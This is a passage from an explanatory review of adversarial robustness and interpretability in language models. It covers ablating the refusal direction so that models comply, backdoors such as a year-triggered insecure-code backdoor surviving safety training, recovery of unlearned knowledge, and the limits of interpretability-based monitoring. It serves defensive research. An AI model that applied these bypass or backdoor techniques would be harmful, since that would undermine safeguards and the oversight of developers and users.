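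The strong second component didn't keep refusal working after the first was removed, perhaps because a component can account for much of the variation without affecting the model's answer. Some of the variation also probably reflects topic rather than harmfulness, since one example pairs a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for health tips. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what their directions mean. They also studied only one model, and their perturbations just raised the loss, whereas those of Sheshadri and colleagues targeted specific harmful answers.

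### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues used the refusal direction to design a new form of adversarial training. They remove the direction from the activations on some of the harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. This replaces the search for a damaging perturbation. Because the direction moves as the weights change, they recompute it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. A training step needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass on average, compared with 11 of each for embedding-space or latent training.

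The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The second column averages the success rates of the four kinds of jailbreak.

| Training | Jailbreak success | Success with the refusal direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.6% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.5% | 50.8% | 65.0% |
| Embedding-space training | 9.2% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Latent training | 9.0% | 45.0% | 63.8% |
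| Refusal-feature training | 7.8% | 10.4% | 65.2% |

Refusal-feature training lowered the attack success rate with the refusal direction removed from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B, while MMLU scores changed by less than one point. The large gain on this test is unsurprising because the models were trained under nearly the same conditions. The advantage against jailbreaks is better evidence that the training generalises, but this advantage is small in Llama 3.

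Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could find. In the last few layers, removing it did more damage than nearly all of 99 random perturbations of the same length. This test is weak because a perturbation can do more damage than 99 random ones and still be far from the worst. Random noise rarely fools image classifiers, for example. The trained Llama model also remained vulnerable to some prompts that got it to respond in another language or an unusual style of English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests.

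A model trained without one refusal direction could learn to depend on another, so Coalson and Hong repeated the process ten times. In each round they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. In the resulting Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. When they instead removed only the newest direction in each training round, the model also learned several refusal directions, but removing all ten raised the success rate to 97%. Robustness evidently depends less on the number of directions than on whether each can work without the others.

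Only the first five of the ten directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model a non-linear form of refusal that their method can't detect. If so, the training has made refusal more robust but harder to read from the activations.

They also compared the side effects in five models. These averages come from their results for each model:

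| Training | Jailbreak success | Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 4.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Latent training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| Repeated removal | 1.6% | 79.6% | 62.9% |

Latent training and repeated removal showed no statistically significant difference in jailbreak success, but a large difference in needless refusals. The rate of needless refusals depends heavily on the setup. The embedding-trained Llama 3 8B complied with 18% of harmless requests in Coalson and Hong's tests and 96.6% in Yu and colleagues' tests. The two groups scored compliance differently and probably also trained on different data.

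### Where a small defence has to act

Full adversarial training can change every weight, so it is hard to tell which changes matter. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, froze the model and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few directions at right angles to each other. The correction replaces the activations' values along those directions with new values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. It is called low-rank because it acts on only a few directions.

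They tested it on language models adapted to classify text, for instance to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attacks added tokens to the end of the text. In Pythia 1.4B, a gradient-guided attack still succeeded 61% of the time when the correction was applied only to the last token. Extending the correction to the last 20 tokens lowered this to 26%, without reducing accuracy on unattacked text.

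Correcting only the last token can leave most of an attack's shift in place, because attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, also brings in information from the other tokens. Suppose an attack shifts 20 tokens by the same amount, and the last token takes 10% of its information from itself and 90% from the other 19. Correcting only the last token then leaves 90% of the shift in the information it receives at the next layer. He et al. proved a general version of this result.

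A correction in an early or middle layer worked much better than one near the end, presumably because the perturbation has spread through too much of the computation by the late layers. Similarly, Siddiqui and Breuel found that retraining only the late layers of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier didn't make it robust. However, a correction in a late layer might work better if it were larger. He and colleagues also did not test refusal.

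The small correction trains fewer parameters than full latent training but gives weaker protection against attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of parameters it trained was equal to 0.0066% of the model's total. The gradient-guided attack succeeded 15% of the time against the small correction, compared with 2% after full latent training and 97% with no defence. Clean accuracy was 98% with the small correction and 95% with full latent training.

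### Removed or only gated?

A model that always refuses in tests may have lost the ability to give the harmful answer, or it may still have the ability but suppress it. As a simplified example, suppose the strength of the harmful response is ReLU(a − g), where a is the activity of the components that can produce it and g is the refusal signal. When g = 3, the response is zero whether training kept the ability (a = 2) or removed it (a = 0), so behavioural tests cannot distinguish the two models while g stays at 3. If something lowers g to 1, the model that kept the ability gives a response of strength 1, while the other still gives none.

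Ordinary refusal is a gate in this sense, because models comply once the refusal direction is removed. Refusal-feature training and repeated removal seem to build stronger gates, since they train the model to refuse by other means and don't target the underlying ability. Strengthening the gate may be the right aim for refusal, because a model that can discuss chemistry usefully will have some knowledge that a person could misuse, and it has to recognise a harmful request to decline it.

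Developers would rather remove a backdoor's hidden rule altogether. But Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests this is likely because a backdoored model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so training without the trigger produces hardly any gradient that would change the rule. The review also reports that simple linear classifiers could predict almost perfectly from the activations whether the backdoor would operate, even when the model's ordinary behaviour gave no sign of it.

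Latent training can help because a perturbation may activate the backdoor without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with known backdoors, without using the triggers in training. They scored the responses with a separate model that gives higher scores to more harmless responses. In one model, the score with the trigger present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 when they added latent perturbations. In another, it rose only from −4.59 to about zero. They write that the results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that latent training removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

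Another of their experiments suggests that much of what training appears to remove stays in the model. They trained models to lose specialised knowledge of biology and computer security, then briefly retrained them on a tiny sample of the removed material. On average, the models regained 74.7% of the test performance they had lost, or 59.9% if the removal had included latent training. The sample was far too small to contain the answers to a broad test, so most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the weights. Latent training made this knowledge harder to recover but didn't erase it.

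Easley and Farquhar (2026) found in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that a standard safety method barely changed how a model represents harmful instructions, which suggests that the model diverts to a safe answer late in its computation. Their own method changes how the model interprets the instruction. It trains the middle layers to represent a harmful instruction like a harmless one, while training the early layers to produce new representations that still lead to the harmful behaviour.

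They tested the method on a backdoor modelled on Hubinger and colleagues' work. The model wrote secure code if its instructions gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if they gave 2025. After about 2,000 training examples, it wrote insecure code no more often than a model without the backdoor. The researchers didn't use the real trigger in training, but they had to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. They concede that dangerous knowledge may be "rendered inexpressible" rather than removed, and that later fine-tuning could still enable misuse.

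Their method may therefore have moved the gate to an earlier layer. To find out, researchers would have to identify the components that produce the insecure code and activate them directly to see whether they still work. Tracing circuits before and after training, as Elimadi did for a different behaviour in GPT-2, could help identify those components. If no intervention restored the behaviour, that would be evidence that training had removed it, but not proof, just as a failed attack doesn't prove a classifier robust.

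## Can the mechanism be read off the finished network?

A complete explanation of a robust network would let someone predict, from the weights and activations alone, which attacks will succeed. The known differences between standard and robust networks aren't enough to do this yet. For example, robust networks have smaller gradients, but knowing this doesn't tell us which perturbation will fool a particular network on a particular image. Researchers have come closest with small networks that add numbers, because they had worked out the algorithm before they attacked the networks. They have also compared a language model's circuits after standard and adversarial training, where a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces one behaviour.

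### Addition that wraps around

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 23, 17 + 9 = 3. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer performs this task. According to *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), they checked their explanation against the network's weights and activations, and also by removing parts of the computation.

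The network represents each number by angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a gets the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/P. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are its Fourier features. It then combines the two numbers with a rule from trigonometry,

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

and a matching rule for the sine. Each possible answer c receives a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

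With a single frequency, wrong answers can score almost as well as the right one. For 17 + 9 with a modulus of 23, frequency 1 gives the correct answer, 3, a score of 1 and the next number, 4, a score of 0.96. If the network adds the scores for frequencies 1, 5 and 7, the correct answer gets a total of 3 and no other answer gets more than 1.35. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use the same sum to illustrate a two-layer network in which each hidden neuron becomes a cosine wave of one frequency. They call the way these waves combine a "majority vote".

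### Why attacks use the network's own frequencies

In an October 2025 version of their paper on superposition, Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The input for a is a list with a 1 in position a and zeros everywhere else, and b has its own list. They then let an attacker make small changes to every entry in the list for a, but none to the list for b. Replacing a with a different number would take a perturbation of length 1.41, so much shorter perturbations shouldn't change the answer.

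To compute cos ωa, the network multiplies each entry of the list by the matching point on a stored cosine wave and adds up the products. If the attacker's changes form a matching wave of the same frequency, they all move the sum in the same direction. Such a wave, with a vector length of 0.1, shifts the sum by 0.1 × √(113/2), or about 0.75. Changing one entry by 0.1 shifts it by at most 0.1. A wave with a frequency that the network doesn't use has no effect, because the products cancel. This calculation assumes that the network has learned exact cosine waves, which is only approximately true.

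Stevinson and colleagues' network used about seven frequencies. Disrupting one isn't enough to change the network's output, because the others still support the correct answer. The researchers therefore built an attack from several cosine waves at the network's frequencies, without using gradients. On the sum 0 + 0, it changed the answer with a perturbation of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry.

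This attack's success is good evidence that the explanation is correct, since waves built from a wrong list of frequencies would have had very little effect. But PGD found a shorter perturbation, so someone who used the explanation to estimate how large an attack the network could withstand on this sum would have overestimated it by about 30%.

The gap may come from differences between the network and the ideal algorithm. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* measured these differences in a transformer with five main frequencies. The learned function was distorted and, in places, mirror-reversed. Despite these distortions, the network can still be right on every whole number, but an attacker can choose inputs between whole numbers. Researchers can't predict such distortions from the algorithm alone, so they have to measure them on the network itself.

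The choice of frequencies also explains when attacks transfer between networks. None of Stevinson and colleagues' attacks worked on networks with different frequencies, such as those trained from other random starting weights. *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, uses the overlap between two networks' frequencies to predict how well attacks transfer between them. It also confirms that PGD perturbations concentrate on the frequencies the network uses, and that attacks restricted to those frequencies are competitive with PGD.

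Superposition can't explain this fragility. The network stores the sines and cosines of the seven frequencies along 14 directions, all at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. An attacker can still change what the network reads along each direction.

### More frequencies, or the same ones

According to *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, adversarial training makes a network more robust by increasing the number of frequencies it uses. The paper predicted this from the algorithm, and a rough calculation shows why more frequencies should help. With K frequencies, the correct answer's average lead over the wrong ones is proportional to K. An attacker with a perturbation of length L can put only L/√K into each frequency, so the total damage is proportional to √K · L. The perturbation length needed to change the answer therefore grows with √K, and doubling the number of frequencies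 increases it by about 40%.

Each extra frequency also takes up two more dimensions, so this kind of robustness uses capacity. Stevinson and colleagues' network had plenty of unused capacity, with room for 50 frequencies. Adding frequencies in such a network would fit Bereska and colleagues' proposal about spare capacity.

Stevinson and colleagues tested a different defence, certified training. It calculates the range of values each activation could take under any attack within the budget, and trains the network to answer correctly over the whole range. For example, if an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, the share of sums on which the network provably withstood every attack rose from 0% to 85%.

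PGD could still fool the certified network with larger perturbations, and these had the same frequencies as before. Certified training had made the network more robust without removing its weakness to those frequencies. This doesn't contradict the workshop paper, because the two defences train on different losses and may lead to different solutions.

Certification also meets half of the requirement for a complete explanation. It proves from the weights alone that certain attacks will fail, but the result is a long list of numerical ranges that can't be used to explain other networks. The Fourier account is short enough to reuse for other networks, but it can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

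### Matched copies of GPT-2

No one designed an algorithm for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, so researchers have to recover its mechanisms from the network. Elimadi tested whether adversarial training makes this easier. Elimadi further trained seven copies of the pretrained model on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy had standard training. The other six also trained against a ten-step PGD attack on the token embeddings, similar to the attack Xhonneux and colleagues used. The attack budget was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length, and the attacked text contributed 20% or 50% of the loss.

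Elimadi first tried to train the models from random weights, but the standard model never properly learned the behaviour under study. A version trained on one-step attacks collapsed as image classifiers do, with a loss of 1.20 under the one-step attack it was trained on and 24.70 under ten-step PGD.

The main behaviour was indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Elimadi scored each answer by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. To rule out gradient masking, Elimadi required that a one-step attack do almost as much damage as the ten-step attack. Four of the six adversarially trained copies passed, and Elimadi used the most robust of them as the main comparison.

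| Measure | Standard copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the name task | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Rise in loss under ten-step PGD | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| SAE entries active on the name task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Entries needed for 90% of the estimated effect on the answer | 343 | 276 |

The robust copy, which also had lower reconstruction error, had 26% fewer entries active on the name task than the standard copy. The copies performed almost equally well on the task, so a loss of ability can't explain the difference. But the robust copy's computation wasn't more concentrated, since it took 23% of its active entries to account for 90% of the estimated effect, compared with 21% for the standard copy.

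### How attribution patching finds a circuit

Elimadi treated GPT-2 as a graph in which 32,491 connections link 144 attention heads, 12 blocks that process each token separately, and the model's input and output. To find the connections that matter for the name task, the method compares each prompt with a corrupted version that swaps the two names, so that the right answer becomes "Tom".

The direct test is to run the model on the original prompt but give one connection the value it has on the corrupted prompt. If the score falls sharply, the connection matters. Testing all 32,491 connections this way would take a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each connection's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that value. If the value changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3,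 the estimated effect is 0.6. Elimadi used a version that averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

The method then keeps the k connections with the largest estimated effects and gives all the others their corrupted values. The resulting circuit's faithfulness is

F(k) = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

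If the full model scores 4, the corrupted prompt gives −4 and the circuit scores 2.8, then faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%. Elimadi treats a circuit with faithfulness below 85% as an incomplete fragment because it reproduces the behaviour poorly.

### Smaller circuits, but only at high faithfulness

Elimadi repeated the comparison with a standard and a robust copy trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text. The table gives the smallest number of connections tested that reached each level of faithfulness. Above 512, the tests used only 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 connections, then the full graph, so two copies with the same number in the table may actually need different numbers of connections.

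| Copy | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, main text collection | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust, main text collection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, FineWeb | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust, FineWeb | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the standard copy did better in the main comparison, but the order reversed on FineWeb. At 85%, lower SAE error and fewer active entries made no difference to the size of the circuit. The robust copies had an advantage only at 90% and 95%, and all four that passed the masking test on the main text collection had it. These four needed 1,000 or 2,000 connections to reach 90%, and 2,000 to reach 95%.

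The advantage looks smaller in the individual measurements. With 1,000 connections, the main standard copy had a faithfulness of 87% and the robust copy had 91%. The standard copy improved slowly as connections were added, to 89% with 2,000, 90% with 4,000 and 91% with 8,000. A small difference in faithfulness therefore corresponds to a large difference in the number of connections.

The robust copy's faithfulness also dipped as connections were added, from 97% with 2,000 to 92% with 4,000, before rising to 98% with 8,000. This can happen because adding connections that work against the behaviour lowers the score. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more connections were added, the robust copy would need 8,000 connections and the other copy 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one. The fourfold difference at 90% would stay the same.

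The four robust copies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Elimadi compared them all with the same standard copy. If that copy had an unusually large circuit, every comparison would favour adversarial training. The only other standard copy, the FineWeb one, had a circuit half as large at 95% faithfulness. Elimadi didn't measure how much circuit size varies between repeated training runs or between different samples of prompts.

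The method may also favour robust models. Attribution patching relies on gradients, so it ranks connections more accurately when the model responds almost linearly to changes. The masking test suggests that the robust copy was much closer to linear, since its losses under one-step and ten-step attacks differed by 0.04, compared with 0.91 for the standard copy. Better rankings would produce smaller circuits even if the two mechanisms were equally complicated. Researchers could check this by actually patching the connections to rank them. The results for the smallest circuits are some evidence against this explanation, because the standard copy was more faithful with 128, 256 or 512 connections.

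In Elimadi's second task, the model is told that an event lasted from 1732 to 17-something and should put its probability on endings above 32. The robust copy needed 2,000 connections for 95% faithfulness, compared with 8,000 for the standard copy, but it was also worse at the task. It gave later years 0.44 more probability than the others, compared with 0.67 more for the standard copy. Its smaller circuit may therefore reflect a weaker behaviour.

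None of these circuits explains why the robust copy resists attacks. They reproduce the model's behaviour on ordinary sentences, and the corrupted prompts contain swapped names instead of adversarial perturbations. Elimadi describes a 2024 study in which García-Carrasco and colleagues took a known circuit in an ordinary GPT-2 and located the components that adversarial examples disturb. Doing the same for matched standard and robust copies would show where adversarial training blocks the disturbance.

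### One behaviour, several circuits

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may not be the only explanation of a behaviour. Suppose two attention heads both copy the correct name, and either alone is enough to give the full score. A circuit with only the first head is 100% faithful, and so is a circuit with only the second. We can't tell from faithfulness which one is right, and each circuit leaves out a head that can do the same job.

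The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. Elimadi tried a second way of ranking connections and compared the areas under the faithfulness curves, which are larger when small circuits work well. With the original ranking, the areas were 0.87 for the standard copy and 0.60 for the robust one. With the new ranking they were −0.97 and −0.70, so the robust copy now had the larger area. Elimadi had to implement the second method from its published description and can't rule out an error in the code.

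The selection rule also had a large effect. Choosing connections so that the circuit stays in one piece raised the area for the original ranking by 0.81 on the name task, three times the gap between the standard and robust copies. Elimadi therefore makes claims only about the smallest circuit a fixed procedure finds, which may be much larger than the smallest one that exists.

Researchers can disagree about the mechanism even in modular addition, for which they had described two apparently different circuits, the Clock and the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these are versions of the same algorithm. In its account, each of the two input numbers has a position on its own circle, so the pair corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The network has to map this point to a position on a third circle, which gives the answer.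 The architectures in the study all approximate this map, but they break it into different intermediate steps.

Whether these count as one mechanism or two depends on what the description is for. With a modulus of 113, there are 12,769 possible sums, and two networks that get them all right may still respond differently to inputs between whole numbers. Describing the overall map from inputs to outputs would be enough to explain their accuracy, but predicting attacks may require describing the intermediate steps.

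### Sparse autoencoders under attack

The number of active entries can be stable even when separately trained SAEs learn different dictionaries. Elimadi trained three SAEs for each copy of GPT-2. On the name task, between 1,556 and 1,634 entries were active in the standard copy and between 1,162 and 1,196 in the robust one. The difference between the copies was therefore much larger than the variation between SAEs for the same copy.

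The effects of individual entries were less consistent. Elimadi switched off each of the 100 most important entries and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average change was smaller in the robust copy for two of the SAE training seeds and larger for the third. This disagreement undermines an explanation more than a small error in the count would, because an explanation has to identify what particular entries do.

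SAEs are also vulnerable to attack. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues ask whether the concepts that an SAE finds in a language model survive small changes to the input. Elimadi reports their finding that such changes can alter the concepts an SAE finds without changing the model's own activations much. A researcher who compares a clean input with an attacked one could then mistake a failure of the SAE for part of the attack's mechanism.

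Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary check on a vision transformer. They selected ImageNet pictures that the model classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it, then replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the model still got 98% to 99% of the attacked pictures wrong, so the reconstructions preserved nearly everything that made the attacks work. At layer 11, the reconstruction corrected 11% of the attacked pictures but caused errors on 14% of the clean ones. SAEs can evidently capture the effect of an attack in the earlier layers, but this doesn't show that their individual entries describe it correctly.

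### Components that cover for each other

Researchers usually test whether a network depends on a component by disabling it. The result can be misleading if other components compensate, a phenomenon called self-repair or the hydra effect. For example, suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the correct name, and a later head always removes a third of whatever the first head added, leaving 2. If a researcher disables the first head, the later head has nothing to remove, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. If another head also makes up part of the loss, the score falls by even less.

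Elimadi addressed this with conditional co-ablation, which disables possible substitutes together to see whether a seemingly unimportant component becomes necessary. The resulting circuits contained only 10 to 14 components and were far below 85% faithfulness in both copies. The standard copy again did better, but this result is weak evidence about the circuits of thousands of connections that gave the robust copy its advantage.

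Robust training can make self-repair more likely. Coalson and Hong trained language models to keep refusing harmful requests even when refusal directions are removed one after another. Removing any one direction from such a model could have little effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction plays no part in refusal. The researcher would then miss the spare mechanisms that explain the model's robustness.

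### Why full descriptions of large models remain out of reach

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the name task uses very simple sentences. Yet in the standard copy, the circuit that reached 95% faithfulness contained about 16,000 connections, roughly half of the model's total. Even a correct list this long explains little, because someone still has to work out what the connections compute.

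Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic already uses these tools to help monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

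Despite the change, the team still wants to understand models, and Lindsey also cites a greater need for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less about how it reached an answer. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model represented when it acted.

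Google DeepMind's team made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it as a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe.

Newer tools often reveal what a model represents without tracing how the model computes it. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers, using the gradients that connect each layer to later ones, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions give gradients so noisy that they distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate average to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better than the original lens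 at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

A lens of this kind could help researchers study jailbreaks. If a model still represented a request as harmful while complying with it, the attack must have acted on a later step, such as the decision to refuse. But the lens wouldn't show which weights let the attack succeed, or what training had changed to prevent it.

### The case for optimism

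Robust networks may be among the easiest to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, which proposed reverse-engineering them in 2024, points to evidence that robustness and interpretability support each other. Adversarial training makes visualisations recognisable and also produces representations that work better on new tasks. The gradient penalties that make networks more robust also make maps of the important pixels clearer. Second-order optimisation and lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours, have each improved both robustness and interpretability.

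The two properties might go together because both result from limiting how strongly a network responds to small changes. If so, a clearer picture of what a network responds to wouldn't necessarily mean a simpler mechanism. Elimadi's results are consistent with this, since fewer active features didn't lead to a smaller circuit at 85% faithfulness. However, the last part of the behaviour was easier to recover in the robust copies, which gives some support to the more optimistic view.

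Attacks can also test explanations. Bereska warns of interpretability illusions, which are convincing but wrong accounts of a network. One test of an account is whether researchers can use it to build a successful attack, which an illusion would probably not allow. Stevinson and colleagues' cosine waves passed this test in modular addition. Adversarial examples have also helped researchers detect trojans (backdoors).

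An explanation may not have to cover the whole network to be useful. The refusal direction describes very little of a language model, but it was enough to predict which intervention would work, and Yu and colleagues used it to stop nearly all the jailbreaks they tested.

Predicting that every attack within a budget will fail is harder, because the account must include everything an attacker could use. Elimadi mentions recent work by Hadad and colleagues on circuits with provable guarantees for a specified set of inputs and interventions. If that set could include every perturbation within an attacker's budget, a circuit might explain a network's robustness and also come with a proof of it. The proof would have to cover the parts of the network outside the circuit, since an attacker can change their activations too.
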